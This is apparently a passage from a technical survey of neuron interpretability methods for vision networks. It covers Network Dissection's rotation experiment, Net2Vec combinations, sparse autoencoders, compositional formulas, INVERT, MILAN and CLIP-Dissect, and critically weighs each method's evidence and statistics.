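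Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images of single units with those of random directions. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of a layer's activations on image $x$. The top images of unit $i$ are those with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the product is that unit's activation. For a random direction, they replaced $e_i$ with a list of random weights $v$ and collected the images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), v \rangle$. In a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top images of one unit shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those of one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs also seemed to share a theme, both for units and for random directions.

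The comparison rests entirely on visual impressions. Szegedy and colleagues don't report how often a theme held or whether anyone judged the rows without knowing their origin. Some of their themes are also very loose. They describe one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", which fits many digits. They acknowledge that top images don't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

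### Two hypotheses and a random rotation

Replacing all of a layer's channels with random mixtures of those channels can distinguish between Bau and colleagues' two hypotheses. Under the any-direction hypothesis, concepts lie along most directions, so the layer will match about as many concepts as before, though different ones. Under the special-axes hypothesis, training has lined concepts up with the channels, so the layer will match fewer.

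For example, in a layer with one channel for lamps and one for grass, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, (lamp + grass)/√2 and (grass − lamp)/√2. The sum responds strongly to both lamps and grass, so it matches neither concept as well as the original channels did, although the two new units together still carry all the information. If the any-direction hypothesis were true, a mixture like this would usually match some other concept as well as the original channels matched theirs.

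Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places205. They filled a 256 by 256 matrix with random numbers from a normal distribution and adjusted its rows until each had length one and was perpendicular to all the others. This produced a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, with every rotation equally likely. If $f(x)$ is the vector of original activations, the rotated activations are $r = Qf(x)$, so each rotated unit is a weighted sum of all 256 channels. Because an orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, the rotation loses no information and no two of the new units are near copies of each other.

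Network Dissection then scored the rotated units in the same way as the original ones. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors (distinct concepts matched by at least one unit) than the original layer, which contradicts the hypothesis that any direction in the layer's representation space is as interpretable as the individual units.

They also tried partial rotations, $Q^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Any rotation can be broken up into turns within separate planes, and $Q^{\alpha}$ multiplies the angle of each turn by $\alpha$. The number of unique detectors fell as $\alpha$ increased. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. The count dropped in both networks, but more in the Places365 network, which they attribute to its having more detectors to begin with.

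The 80% drop is in the number of concepts that pass a cutoff, and the scores themselves need not have fallen by 80%. In MIT CSAIL's list for a scene-trained AlexNet, only 16 of the 102 detectors reached 0.10. If every score in that list fell by 60%, only those 16 would still pass, and the layer would lose 84% of its detectors. A moderate loss of overlap in each unit could therefore produce most of the reported drop. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends heavily on the cutoff.

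### The same network with fewer detectors

Rotating the activations doesn't have to change what the network does. Write the original network as $g(f(x))$, where $g$ stands for all the layers after conv5. Define a new second half, $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, which turns the activations back before using them. Because $Q^{T}Q = I$ for an orthogonal matrix,

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The two networks give the same output for every image, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

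In this proof, the later layers are given the exact inverse of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training could compensate for a rotation without being given the inverse. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze it up to pool5 (the pooled output of conv5), and retrained the three fully connected layers above it from random weights. In one condition, they inserted a random rotation between pool5 and the retrained layers.

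| Condition | Accuracy on Places365 |
|---|---|
| Original network | 50.3% |
| Top layers retrained, no rotation | 51.9% |
| Top layers retrained on rotated activations | 51.7% |

The close agreement is expected, because a fully connected layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can learn weights that undo the rotation.

The number of unique detectors therefore measures how well concepts line up with channels, not how much a layer encodes about them. A network with a low count may encode the same concepts along directions that don't line up with individual channels. This matters when ranking network designs and training tasks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection examines only single units. Networks differ in how much they mix concepts across units, so comparing them unit by unit can hide differences between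 them.

### A "head" detector that only looked good

For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues showed the best single channel in conv5 beside the best unit from the rotated layer. For most of the five, the channel had both the higher IoU and the more consistent top images. "Head" was an exception, because the rotated unit's top images looked so consistent that a viewer would readily have called it a head detector. Its IoU over the whole of Broden was still lower than the single channel's.

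The top images did show heads, and the unit was strongly active on them. But the IoU also counts the unit's misses and false alarms over the whole collection. Szegedy and colleagues had compared only top images, on which this rotated unit does well.

A rough calculation suggests how a random mixture of channels could get such top images. The squares of a rotated unit's 256 weights add up to one, so a typical weight is about 1/16. But among 256 rotated units, one will usually give the head channel a weight nearly three times as large. That could be enough to put the few photographs where the head channel is exceptionally active among the unit's top images, even if its activation on other photographs depends mostly on the remaining 255 channels. Zhou and colleagues don't analyze the weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

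### Why training might favor the channels

The most likely reason for channels to be special is the step that sets negative totals to zero, which acts on each channel separately. Suppose the totals in two channels are 1 and −1. The step leaves 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first can change the totals to 0 and about −1.4. The step then leaves 0 and 0, and no later layer can recover the signal. A rotation before this step therefore changes what the network computes, while one after it can be reversed. As a result, training can favor putting some patterns on channels and not others.

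A network's nonlinear steps make its channels special, but that doesn't mean each channel should carry a single human concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses the possibility that a network encodes more features than it has perpendicular directions. The features would then overlap and interfere, and the network would use its nonlinear steps to limit the interference. On this view, those steps also let the network spread its features across several channels.

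Batch normalization seems to weaken the alignment. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with it at every convolutional layer. The network's accuracy was 50.5%, against about 50.0% for the standard version, but it had significantly fewer unique detectors. They conjecture that batch normalization "whitens" the activations, evening out differences in scale, which makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. The effect would resemble that of a random rotation.

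The conjecture is plausible, but they didn't test it. Batch normalization rescales each channel separately without removing the correlations between channels, so it isn't full whitening, and the network still sets negative totals to zero channel by channel. Batch normalization also can't prevent alignment entirely, because ResNet uses it throughout and had the most unique detectors of all the designs they compared (helped by its wide layers). A direct test would be to search for a rotation of the normalized layer that restores the missing detectors.

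### Better than random, but not necessarily best

Bau and colleagues describe the channels as a "meaningful decomposition learned by the network". The rotation experiment supports a weaker claim, made in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

Beating a random rotation is only weak evidence that the channels are the best directions for representing a network's concepts. Rotations of a 256-dimensional space have 32,640 independent angles, and a random draw is very unlikely to land near a good choice of all of them. If the concepts lay along axes tilted moderately away from the channels, the channels would still beat a random basis, much as they did in the experiment. Every rotated basis also has exactly 256 units at right angles to each other, but the network could have more concepts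 than that, lying at other angles. A stronger test would compare the channels with directions chosen because they match concepts well.

### Learned combinations of channels

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, let the concept labels choose the direction. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and divided the Broden images into a training part and a validation part. For each of 682 concepts with pixel labels, they found the channel with the best IoU on the training images. They also learned a weight $w_k$ for every channel in the layer and predicted that a pixel shows the concept when

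$$\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big) > 0,$$

where $A_k$ and $T_k$ are the channel's activation map and threshold, as in Network Dissection, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the channel is strongly active and 0 elsewhere. A single channel is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. They scored both on the validation images.

A second task was to classify whether an image contains a given concept, using each channel's average activation. This task also covered scenes and textures, bringing the total to 1,189 concepts. The single-channel version used a new classifier trained only on the channel with the largest weight.

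| Share of concepts on which the learned combination did at least as well as one channel | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether an image contains it | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The gains were often large, and for colors some combinations did up to four times as well as the best channel. When a combination did worse than the best channel, the usual cause was a shortage of examples. In the second task, 103 of the 133 conv5 failures involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images, so the combination's many weights had probably overfit those images. In the pixel task, some failures involved objects covering less than 1% of the image.

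Detecting most concepts required only some of the layer's channels. When Fong and Vedaldi used only the conv5 channels with the largest weights, performance at picking out a concept's pixels peaked at eight channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors. Performance at deciding whether an image contained a concept came close to its best with about 15 channels for scenes and leveled off by 50 for most other categories.

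Some channels were also the best match for many concepts, while a good number in most layers were the best match for none. Channel 66 in conv5 scored well for sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torso of a pastoral animal. The best single channels for "dog" and "train" each scored zero on many images that contained the concept, often because none of the channel's activations passed the threshold.

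These results still don't support the any-direction hypothesis. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, channels with higher IoU also tended to get larger weights in the learned combination, and the correlation was statistically significant. Single channels do carry information about concepts, but for most concepts one channel carries only part of the information in the layer.

Combinations have more freedom than single channels because the program fits a weight for every channel to the labels of the training images. With a single channel, it only picks the best one in the pixel task, and adjusts one weight and a constant in the second task. Scoring on separate validation images keeps a combination from getting credit for patterns that occur only in the training images. But the program can still find a useful direction that the network's later layers never use, so a good combination is evidence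 of what information a layer contains, but not of how the network divides that information up.

Another problem is that Fong and Vedaldi compute IoU only over images that contain the concept. The IoU of a "dog" combination would not fall if the combination were also strongly active on cushions in photographs without dogs. Fong and Vedaldi's IoU scores are therefore not comparable with Network Dissection's, and the pixel task can't establish selectivity across the whole collection. The second task can test selectivity better because half of its test images lack the concept.

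Fong and Vedaldi also use the weights to study how concepts relate. In conv5, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" and "horse", with cosine similarities of 0.81 and 0.73, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting "green" from "grass" and adding "blue" gave a direction whose closest concept was "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17, so the example is suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Directions from sparse autoencoders

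A sparse autoencoder finds directions without any labels. Given a layer's activations $v$, it computes a longer list $z$ and rebuilds $v$ from it:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{T}z + b.$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to make $\hat{v}$ close to $v$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The function $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature and can serve as a unit. Unlike the units of a rotated layer, features can outnumber the original channels, and their directions need not be perpendicular.

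Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compared sparse autoencoder features with the original units of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They used a version of CLIP built on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and updates a list of numbers for each. They scored each unit or feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. They measured similarity with a separate vision network, DINOv2, and gave more weight to pairs of images that both activated the unit or feature strongly. In each of the five layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best feature of a standard autoencoder with no more features than the layer has units scored between 0.57 and 0.73. With 64 times as many features, the best one reached 1.00.

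In each of 1,000 questions, participants chose which of two sets of top images was more focused on one thing. Their majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. When the scores differed by less than 0.1, it matched 56% of the time, barely above chance.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.57 still overstates the difference. Pach and colleagues rescale each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. An original CLIP unit takes positive and negative values, so an image with a middling activation may get a weight near one half. The unit's score then comes out close to the average similarity of unrelated images, whatever its top images show. A sparse feature is exactly zero on most images, so those images don't affect its score. A unit can therefore score higher by being sparse as well as by being consistent. The two figures also cover only the best unit in each group, and larger groups have more chances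 to contain an extreme one.

The comparison is also consistent with the rotation experiment. Most of the CLIP units came from the transformer's running sums, to which each layer adds its output. The main reason to expect readable axes in AlexNet's conv5 is that negative values there are set to zero one coordinate at a time, and no step does this to the running sums.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They then looked for the feature that best matched each human-labeled object class in the ADE20K photographs. They compared the autoencoder with three older ways of finding structure. K-means sorts activations into clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks perpendicular directions along which the activations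 vary most, so it is a rotation chosen from the data. SemiNMF builds activations out of parts in amounts that can't be negative.

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 | Precision in a feature's top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

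Average precision is the mean of the precision at each true occurrence of the class when all image patches are ranked by the feature's activation, so both misses and false alarms lower it. The last column covers only the top patches. K-means ranks first in that column but last on average precision, much like the rotated "head" unit, which looked good only at the top of its ranking.

The autoencoder's average precision is more than double that of PCA, though it also has many more features, since Beattie and colleagues fitted PCA with at most 1,024 components. K-means had 16,384 clusters and did worst, so having many features isn't enough by itself. The result favors autoencoder features over PCA directions, but the comparison omits DINOv3's original units, so it doesn't show how much the autoencoder features improve on single units.

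Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the features with labels for bird attributes and everyday objects. They scored the matches with $F_1$, which combines precision and recall and ranks matches in the same order as IoU. They also ran the test on two controls that the earlier comparisons lacked, random activations and an untrained autoencoder with random weights.

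The trained features matched the labels clearly better than either control. The untrained autoencoder's score rose with its size because more features could match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract that score before comparing sizes. Pach and colleagues' similarity score, averaged over all features, hardly distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. Klotz and colleagues concede that it was not designed to evaluate a whole autoencoder, and an average could hide a few excellent features.

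Even the trained features fell well short of the test's upper limit, set by linear classifiers fitted to the labels. Combining up to three features per concept worked better than using one. An attribute such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, so autoencoder features still need to be combined, as Fong and Vedaldi found for channels.

A feature can also match a label well because it detects something that often occurs with the labelled attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off with that attribute. In TopK autoencoders, a common type, the match with bird labels improved with size up to 2,048 features, but the response to the edited photographs peaked at a small size and then fell sharply.

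## Scores with combined concepts and open vocabularies

Fong and Vedaldi combined several units to match one concept, while other researchers have combined several concepts to match one unit. Combining concepts can help when a unit gets a low Network Dissection score because it responds to several things, or because Broden has no label for the one thing it responds to.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares two units from models that process both images and text. In the 50 samples that activate it most, one unit is strongly active only on image patches showing lamps. The other is strongly active on people in some samples and on a bracket in others. According to *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*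 (2025), a unit becomes polysemantic when it overlaps with several of the directions a network uses to represent concepts.

### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single label with a formula built from Broden's concepts. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that carries either label. AND keeps only pixels that carry both labels, and NOT excludes pixels that carry a label, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers water and river pixels that aren't labeled blue. They then calculated the formula's IoU with the unit's active region as they would for a single concept.

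Combining concepts with OR can raise the score. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 60 images, of which 30 show lamps, 20 show bicycle wheels and 10 show neither. The whole collection has 60 images of lamps and 40 of wheels, and no image shows both.

| Label | Images with the label and strong activity | Images with either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 30 | 90 | 0.33 |
| Wheel | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
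| Lamp OR wheel | 50 | 110 | 0.45 |

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, which has 512 channels, and used 1,105 concepts. There are about 12 billion ways to write a formula with just three of these concepts, too many to try, so the method uses beam search. The search scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of them with every concept, and keeps the ten best longer formulas. It repeats this until the formulas reach a chosen length, which was at most ten concepts in most of their analysis.

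Beam search can miss the best formula because it drops any formula whose beginning scores poorly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. It uses optimistic estimates of the IoU that unfinished formulas could reach, and drops only those that can't lead to the highest IoU.

With a single concept per unit, the average IoU was 0.059. With up to ten concepts it was 0.099, an increase of 68%. These are some of the units that Mu and Andreas list:

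| Unit | Best single concept | Best formula found with three concepts | IoU with 1, 3 and 10 concepts | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Vineyard | Vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.057, 0.127, 0.133 | Fields of plants |
| 5 | Shelf | Slum OR toilet OR pantry | 0.033, 0.062, 0.074 | Debris |
| 21 | Bookcase | Bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | Bookcases and fire stations |
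| 24 | Fireplace | Fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit | 0.053, 0.058, 0.060 | Beds, fireplaces and other things |

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged 31% of them to be polysemantic. Of the 88 units they found meaningful, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as one for fields of plants. Another 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. For the other 28, the words looked unrelated but the images had something in common. One of these units had the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape", and they concluded that it detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

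A formula can therefore help with both problems, but it doesn't show which one a unit has. "Slum OR toilet OR pantry" could describe a unit that responds to three unrelated things or one that responds to clutter. Mu and Andreas looked at images to decide between such possibilities. For unit 5, the IoU of 0.074 is the formula's score, and the new interpretation, "debris", was not scored.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested a few formulas by using them to predict how the network would respond to edited images. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the category "swimming hole". Making the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole changed the network's prediction to "grotto", and also changed the predictions of several other networks. Another unit contributes to "clean room" and also detects igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed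 the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network that had been analyzed. These tests are better evidence than a high IoU because the predictions could have failed. However, they are a few chosen examples, and each edit probably affected many other units too.

### Why a longer formula can fit noise

Adding a concept to a formula can raise its IoU even when the unit has little to do with that concept. Let $I$ be the number of pixels where the formula holds and the unit is strongly active, and $U$ the number where at least one of these is true. Suppose that OR adds $h$ pixels on which the unit is strongly active and $m$ on which it isn't. The new score is

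$$\frac{I+h}{U+m},$$

which is higher than the old one whenever $h/m > I/U$. At an IoU of 0.06, the unit needs to be strongly active on only about 6% of the added pixels. Some Broden concepts occur in little more than ten images. If one of those images happens to excite the unit over most of the concept's area, for whatever reason, that can be enough.

Adding an AND NOT term is just as easy, since it raises an IoU of 0.06 whenever the unit is strongly active on less than about 6% of the pixels the term removes. The long formula for unit 24 adds "microwave" and excludes wet bars, indoor churches and several other things. These changes raise the IoU only from 0.058 to 0.060 and provide almost no evidence of what the unit detects.

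The number of candidates makes the problem worse, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a limit on the error. If a researcher compares a unit with $|C|$ candidate labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ every measured IoU lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

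of its true value, where $n$ is the number of independent examples on which the unit is active or the label applies. Take $n = 1{,}000$ and a probability of 95%. The limit is then 0.07 for 1,105 single concepts, 0.12 for all formulas of three concepts and 0.20 for all formulas of ten. These are worst cases, and the real error is probably much smaller. Still, the average gain that Mu and Andreas report is only 0.04. Searching for formulas on half of the images and scoring them on the other half would show how much of it is noise.

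Mu and Andreas also found that 42% of the single labels belonged to only one unit, compared with 97% of three-concept formulas and all ten-concept formulas. They take this as a sign that the units are specialized, but with billions of possible formulas, even two very similar units will rarely get the same one. Their results include both "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", which count as different labels although both describe bathrooms.

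La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, checked whether formulas also do better on measures the search doesn't maximize. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, going from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but average precision rose only from 14% to 15% and recall from 15% to 18%. They also hid everything in each image except the region the label covers, and compared the unit's activations with those on the full image. The average similarity was 0.62 for single labels and 0.57 for formulas, so by this measure the formulas were no better. The differences are small compared with the variation between units.

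### Weaker activations

Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's method both describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues used a standard clustering program to sort all of a unit's activations above zero into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU. This was practical because of a faster search, which calculates the exact IoU of about 130 formulas per unit instead of about 40,000 and takes less than two minutes instead of an hour.

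| Range of activations | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The lowest activation range has the highest scores but the least meaningful labels. Most are combinations of common colors, such as "black OR blue OR gray", and the same few recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues also found such labels in every range of untrained networks, and call them default labels because the search returns them when activations are random. Scores from different ranges are therefore not comparable, and a label with an IoU of 0.27 can be less meaningful than one with an IoU of 0.09.

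In the higher activation ranges, La Rosa and colleagues often found labels that became more specific as activation increased. One unit responded to streets in general at lower activations and to streets in particular settings at higher ones. Enlarging the activation maps may cause part of this pattern. Interpolation surrounds every peak with intermediate values, so the middle ranges will include whatever is next to the object that activates the unit most. Consistent with this, La Rosa and colleagues report that lower activations often fall on an object's surroundings.

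In other units, the labels for different activation ranges had little in common. One unit had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so its top images would have shown only part of what it responds to. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the whole range, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the highest activations. They warn that this judgment is subjective. A unit with five formulas also has more chances to include an unrelated concept than a unit with one.

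### Labels for whole images

*CoSy* (2024) points out that Mu and Andreas's formulas still require images with pixel labels and mainly suit convolutional units. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only labels for whole images and one activation per image. It therefore also works on units without an activation map, including those in vision transformers.

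INVERT scores a unit $f$ and a concept by comparing every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A score of 1 means that every image with the concept activates the unit more than any image without it, and 0.5 is chance level. AUC requires no threshold and uses all images. Like Mu and Andreas, Bykov and colleagues use beam search to build formulas, but they maximize AUC instead of IoU.

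They also set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover, because the highest scores usually go to narrow labels. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. A broader formula about public transport and motor vehicles covered 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82.

Even an AUC of 0.96 can allow many false alarms when the concept is rare. Of the collection's 50,000 images, 150 fit the narrower formula. On average, 4% of the images that don't fit, or about 2,000, rank above an image that does.

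Bykov and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney test to check whether a label could be a coincidence. The test compares a unit's activations on images with and without the concept. For a unit in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005. Such a low p-value would be strong evidence against chance if the researcher had chosen the label in advance, but INVERT chooses the best of many. Its concept list for ImageNet contains 1,000 categories and 473 broader classes, and about seven of these would be expected to reach 0.005 by chance.

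The output units of a classifier provide a better test, because researchers know which category each one should detect. INVERT found the right category for 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. This comparison favors INVERT, because a classifier's output units have no activation maps for Network Dissection to compare with labeled pixels. In two networks that mark objects pixel by pixel, Network Dissection was correct about 95% of the time, while INVERT was correct 95% of the time in one and 99% in the other.

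### Written descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit instead of choosing from a list of concepts. It bases the phrase on the 15 images that activate the unit most, with only the strongly active regions visible. To train it, they collected descriptions of such image sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each set, three people on Mechanical Turk described what the images had in common.

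One model learned from these descriptions how likely a person is to write description $d$ for a set of images $E$. Another learned how likely people are to write $d$ for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the description that maximizes

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The second term penalizes phrases that people use for many different units, so that a specific description can beat a vague one.

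To evaluate MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared its descriptions with those people had written for units in networks left out of its training. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38, Network Dissection 0.24 and Mu and Andreas's formulas 0.01. The formulas were probably at a disadvantage because they don't read like ordinary English. When MILAN learned only from convolutional networks and then described units in a vision transformer, it scored 0.34. *DeViL* (2023), a later system trained on the same descriptions, averaged only slightly higher than MILAN, at 0.382 compared with 0.362.

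These scores measure whether MILAN agrees with people who looked at the same 15 images. If the images are misleading, both can be wrong about the unit and still agree. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and say it is not direct evidence of MILAN's reliability. They also show failures in which MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes and missed the cupcakes for a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

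### Choosing words with CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) did not have to collect labels or descriptions for *CLIP-Dissect*. Their method takes a network, any collection of images and any list of words. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, estimates how well each word fits each image. In most experiments, the list contained the 20,000 most common English words.

For each image $x$ and word $t$, CLIP's similarity scores give a probability $p(t \mid x)$ that $t$ is the right word from the list. The computer also gives each image a weight $w_k(x)$ for unit $k$. This falls from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The score of a word is

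$$\sum_x \log\Big(1 + w_k(x)\big(p(t \mid x) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(t).$$

Only the top 100 images contribute to the sum, because the rest have a weight of zero. A word scores high if CLIP assigns it a high probability for nearly all of those 100. As in MILAN, the last term lowers the scores of words that would suit many units.

Oikarinen and Weng compared formulas on the output units of a ResNet-50, using the 1,000 ImageNet categories as the word list. The formula above picked the right category for 95% of the units, while ordinary cosine similarity between CLIP's scores and the unit's activations did so for only 16%. In a network trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect was right for 58% of the output units whose category is in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labeling five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, whereas Network Dissection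 took over four hours.

Units inside the network have no correct labels to compare with, and the results there were less impressive. Oikarinen and Weng themselves judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. CLIP-Dissect works less well for simple local patterns because it doesn't use where in an image a unit is active. Like the 2014 study of top images, it also can't count misses, where an image contains the concept but the unit doesn't respond.

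### A weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, later argued that the images that activate a unit most are not enough to explain it. They set the channels of a ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 ImageNet images. For each channel, they then ranked the images by activation and added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the image that activated the channel most.

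| Images included, from the highest activation down | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.3% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

MILAN uses the 15 images in the first row, and CLIP-Dissect uses the 100 in the second. Each of those 100 images contributes about eight times as much to the total as an average image, but there are so few that together they account for little of it. The total adds up the sizes of all the changes, so thousands of slight changes can outweigh a few large ones.

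Their alternative is to predict the unit's activation on every image from a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, p(c_i \mid x),$$

where $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows concept $c_i$. This probability comes from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The computer chooses at most ten concepts and fits the weights on 70% of the images, and Oikarinen and Weng test the predictions on images that it hasn't used. The sum can give different concepts different strengths, which a formula with AND and OR can't do.

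One unit in the ResNet-50 had large weights for "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". It responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so the dogs would not have appeared among its top images. To compare methods, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with those predicted from its description and scored the result. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. Some advantage is to be expected, because those methods give each unit only one label or phrase and were designed to describe only its strongest activations.

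### Several descriptions for one unit

More recent methods often try to separate a polysemantic unit's concepts before naming them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a model such as CLIP to turn a unit's example images into lists of numbers, then clusters these lists into two groups. It rates the unit as more polysemantic when the groups are less similar. Because there are only two groups, this score can't show how many concepts a unit has.

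*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects samples at several levels of high activation for a unit, sorts them into groups by meaning and describes each group separately. It uses this method on text models, but the same steps could be applied to images. The researcher has to choose the number of groups in advance, so a unit that detects one thing may get several descriptions of it.

Other work tries to enlarge the vocabulary or make the descriptions more precise. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends formulas beyond a fixed vocabulary, although every concept still needs a mask that marks its pixels. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a model that can describe images receives contrasting examples as well as the unit's top images. For 200 units with three labels each, this gave 529 different labels, compared with 390 from the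 top images alone. One unit's top images mostly showed Asian men in business clothes, and the contrasting examples suggested that the men's ethnicity mattered more than their clothes.

Because a more specific label may not be more accurate, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* also uses SigLIP to estimate how well a label fits each image, and measures how closely these estimates follow the unit's activations.

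### Mistakes from the labeling model

Using a second model saves labeling work, but that model's mistakes enter the results, as they did when a segmentation network replaced Broden's human labels. Bykov and colleagues object to MILAN and CLIP-Dissect because researchers now have to understand the explaining model as well as the unit. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well, and may not work for specialized material such as astronomical images.

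A unit's label can depend heavily on CLIP. When the researchers ran CLIP-Dissect with CIFAR-100, a collection that contains no birds, it still gave the correct species for 22 of 59 output units that detect birds. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs, based on similarities that CLIP found between herons and other animals. Because the collection has no pictures of herons, the researchers could not have used it to test whether the units respond to herons.

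A generated description still needs to be tested on new images, with labels from a source that doesn't share the first model's mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write and check a description, because if one model did both, a description based on its mistake could still score highly. In their experiments, both models were versions of SigLIP that they had adjusted using the same ImageNet labels. The two may therefore share some mistakes, and human labels would make the check more independent.

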